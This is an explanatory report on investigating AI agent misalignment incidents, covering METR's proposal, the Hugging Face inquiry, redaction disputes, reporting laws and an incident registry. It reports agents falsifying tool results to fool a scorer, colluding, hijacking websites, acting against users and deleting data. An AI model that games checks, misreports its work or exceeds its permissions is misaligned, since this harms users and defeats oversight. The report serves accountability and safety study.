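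How much the company has to retest when it switches to a new model depends on the fix. If it changed a prompt or relied on the model's training, it should repeat the whole test. It should also retest a monitor, because the new model may reason in a way that the monitor misreads. If the company removed a capability, it mainly has to check that nobody has restored it and that the new model can't reach the same result another way. The company should run the same checks when it changes the scaffold, tools or permissions.

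A company should also reopen a review if the failure recurs too often, and it can set the threshold in advance. Suppose the shop's tests suggest that its agent now fails in at most 0.1% of refunds, or an average of one in 1,000. At that rate, five or more failures in 1,000 refunds would occur by chance less than 0.4% of the time, so at five the shop should assume that the fix isn't working as expected.

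Reviewers may also find that their evidence was incomplete. Anthropic's first search for incidents missed a set of transcripts, and its first explanation relied too heavily on what Claude had written about its own beliefs. Anthropic wanted to disclose the incidents quickly, so it made strong claims that it now says it should have avoided. An early account can still be useful if it separates what the company knows from what it is guessing.

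### METR's proposal for independent investigations

A company that reviews its own agent has reasons to prefer some conclusions to others. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face incident, METR published *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*. METR calls on AI companies to log misalignment incidents systematically and to let outside researchers lead, or at least thoroughly review, investigations of the most serious ones.

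The Decoder describes two groups of questions. One group concerns the behaviour itself:

- Which models took part, under what conditions, and with which safeguards running?
- How did the agents' reasoning change during the incident?
- Did they try to deceive people, and did they collude?
- Would they have done something worse in slightly different circumstances?

Investigators would also ask whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, whether it had appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fixes would reliably address the causes.

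To answer these questions, investigators would need to run every model involved, see complete transcripts or recreate the environments, interview staff, and search the training data for similar behaviour. METR estimates that a full investigation could take weeks or months and suggests a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

The proposal covers more than one unusual case. METR had already worked with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. According to The Decoder, the report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

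### The Hugging Face inquiry as a trial run

METR and Redwood's inquiry, published a month after the proposal, gave investigators much less than METR had asked for.

| METR's proposal | The Hugging Face inquiry |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved | No access to the research model behind most of the activity |
| Complete transcripts or environments | About 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from 7–13 July |
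| Interviews with staff | Conversations with some staff |
| Search of the training data | Outside the agreed scope |
| Assessment of the planned fixes | Outside the agreed scope |
| Weeks or months | Six days on site |

The agreement limited the investigators to studying how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together during the attack. According to Greenblatt's summary for Redwood Research (2026), the terms ruled out questions about how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach went and how good OpenAI's own investigation was. METR took no payment from OpenAI, although OpenAI covered the computing costs. OpenAI also had the right to redact the report.

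Within that scope, the inquiry produced findings that differ from OpenAI's own report. The investigators found that the agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked, and that some agents had falsified tool results in their transcripts. Someone who read only OpenAI's report would not know that either point was in dispute.

OpenAI also invited the investigators back twice to look at more data when the two days originally planned on site were not enough. The investigators call the release of so many transcripts, with the models' unedited reasoning, an excellent precedent.

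Some critics asked why the inquiry covered only one week, when agents had been using message boards since May and broke into more of OpenAI's systems on 19 July. They also objected that investigators couldn't experiment on the main model and had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the incident, to read the transcripts. *Anthropic isn’t talking in that much detail in public*, an online commentary, argues that outsiders may never learn what happened inside OpenAI before and after the attack, and that the company's fixes don't focus on the right things.

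Other critics deny that the inquiry was independent at all. OpenAI set the questions, could remove text, and can decide whether to invite the same investigators again. Those who want to return have a reason to soften their findings, even if nobody asks them to. METR has acknowledged that a related worry, about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders, affected some of its decisions about the report.

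For outside investigators, money seems to be a smaller problem than access. METR reported in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it doesn't need an AI company's fees. But it can't investigate an incident without the company's records. Some critics therefore want the law to require investigations of serious incidents, with the access and editorial freedom that official transport accident investigators have.

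The inquiry is good evidence about what the agents did during one week. It can't show that OpenAI found the right causes or chose the right fixes, because the investigators had agreed not to assess either. The limits on scope probably mattered more than the right to redact, since they left no findings on causes or fixes to redact.

### Access, secrecy and the Anthropic investigation

METR's later work with Anthropic shows how much the terms of access can vary. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have redacted the review or vetoed its publication but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

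For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which wasn't about an incident, Anthropic provided far more evidence and then redacted most of what METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It had the same right for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day. This is an improvement over silent redaction because readers know that something is missing, though they still can't check the conclusions that rest on the redacted evidence.

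ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, on the reasons for the redactions. He said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

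His second reason is fair for a report on what makes AI research faster, but it applies less well to most incident reviews, where readers mainly need to know what an agent did and which safeguards failed. Some of those details could help an attacker, and an account of the causes may reveal how a company trains its models. A company could address both risks by letting a second outside group see the unredacted evidence in confidence and publish whether it agrees.

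Anthropic agreed to broader terms for METR's investigation of its four hacking incidents. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* dates the announcement to 9 September 2026. METR would see transcripts from outside the incident period and talk to employees, who could share confidential information. The agreement was for eight weeks, but Anthropic said it intended to give METR as much time as it needed.

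Eight weeks from the announcement was 4 November, but METR doesn't seem to have published any findings by late that month. The better terms therefore still seem to be only a promise. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes METR's November report as separate from its work on the hacking incidents and gives no result for that work. METR's list of updates had no report on the investigation on 23 November, but the list also leaves out the August report on Hugging Face, so this doesn't prove that METR had published nothing. The two sides may have extended the agreement.

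Voluntary investigations also depend on someone learning about the incident. The Straits Times notes that OpenAI agents hijacked a German-language wiki and many other sites, and that OpenAI chose not to disclose this until Reuters reported it.

### What the law requires

Laws can force a company to report an incident, but they differ on which incidents count and on whether the company has to explain them. Four sets of rules matter most for the developers in these cases:

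- Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices.
- The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers of the most capable general models to meet a separate duty in the Act.
- California's SB 53 covers developers of frontier models.
- New York's RAISE Act also covers frontier developers, and Sidhu and colleagues note that its final version adopts California's definition of a critical safety incident.

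| Rules | Main triggers | Deadline for first report | In force | Must the company explain the causes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death or serious harm to health; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | In practice from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system | It must investigate after reporting |
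| EU code for general-purpose AI | Similar harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days; 5 for a cybersecurity breach | The underlying duty since 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 | Yes, with a root cause analysis |
| California, SB 53 | Death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception of the developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 1 January 2026 | No |
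| New York, RAISE Act | The same as California | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 | No |

The Article 73 dates follow from the EU's decision to postpone its rules for high-risk systems, which The National Law Review covered in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The New York date is from Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

California asks for the date of the incident, the reason it qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. New York's requirements are similar, and a company could meet either state's requirements without knowing why its agent failed.

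Article 73 requires the company to investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action after reporting an incident. Until it has informed the authorities, the company also may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This rule is useful for agents because their logs and memory are easy to destroy during a clean-up. The EU code calls for a root cause analysis, information on any related near misses, and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution.

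The EU code's two stages are the better design because a first report and a full explanation need different deadlines. OpenAI published its technical report 37 days after it linked its agents to Hugging Face, and METR thinks a proper search for causes could take months. A company that had to explain everything within 15 days would mostly be guessing.

Many of the failures in these cases would trigger none of the four. The Replit deletion and the shop's refunds clearly would not. Even the Hugging Face incident might not qualify under California's law, because nobody was hurt. The clause on deception might apply, since agents falsified parts of their transcripts, but they did so mostly to fool an automatic scorer. A regulator would also have to show that the deception materially increased catastrophic risk. The EU code's category for cybersecurity breaches fits better, although most of the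 activity came from a research model that OpenAI never released.

Reporting deadlines also do little to speed up detection. California's 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident, and OpenAI took 69 days from the first message between its agents to understand what was happening.

None of these rules guarantees that the people affected will be warned. In October 2026 the Trump administration told AI companies to notify people affected by their models' incidents and to remedy the problems, according to The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*. This followed Anthropic's disclosure that Claude had submitted forms to government websites, including 20 incomplete visa applications. The demand covers notification and remedies but leaves the company to determine the causes.

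### What shared records add

A company that has had only one incident of a certain kind can learn from other companies' incidents, if someone has collected them. Kumar and colleagues built the Agent Incident Registry for this purpose. They found 602 candidate records across 17 types of source and merged duplicates, which left 487 records from 2022 to 2026. Every record has a source and a supporting quotation, with actual harm recorded separately from harm that was only shown to be possible.

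In 336 of the records, a generative AI system itself took the action. Someone suffered real harm in 81 of these, or 24%. Kumar and colleagues warn against reading this as a 24% chance that deploying an agent leads to harm. The registry counts published events, and nobody knows how many agent runs went well or failed unreported.

The percentage also depends on who publishes. If security researchers disclosed another 100 flaws that had harmed nobody, the percentage would fall from 24% to 19% even though no agent had become safer. Leaving out the ten largest sources raises it to 40%.

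Comparisons within the registry can mislead in the same way. Among the 336 records, real harm occurred in 54% of those involving fully autonomous systems and 8% of those involving assistants. But most of the assistant records are flaws that researchers reported responsibly, which rarely involve real harm, while many of the fully autonomous ones are failures or attacks in the wild. When Kumar and colleagues gave each group in the full catalogue the same mix of sources, the figures were 45% for fully autonomous systems and 42% for assistants. Autonomy may still increase the risk, but the registry can't show whether it does.

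The registry is more useful as a source of test scenarios. A shop that has fixed its refund agent could look up other cases where an agent acted on the wrong person's account and build tests from them. Kumar and colleagues suggest using the registry to find gaps in existing tests, such as missing scenarios that involve no attacker.

The registry is less helpful for choosing a fix. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources don't show how any guardrail performed, and the registry has no information on tool access for any of them. Public reports seldom mention safeguards that worked, so a reviewer can't use these records to compare a payment limit with a monitor.

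Kumar and colleagues also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, and this could have affected which events they collected and how they classified them. A second person checked every record but could see the first person's labels, so the check doesn't measure whether two people would independently agree. Companies could fill many of the gaps by publishing, with each incident, the agent's permissions, the guardrails that were running and the number of runs in which nothing went wrong.
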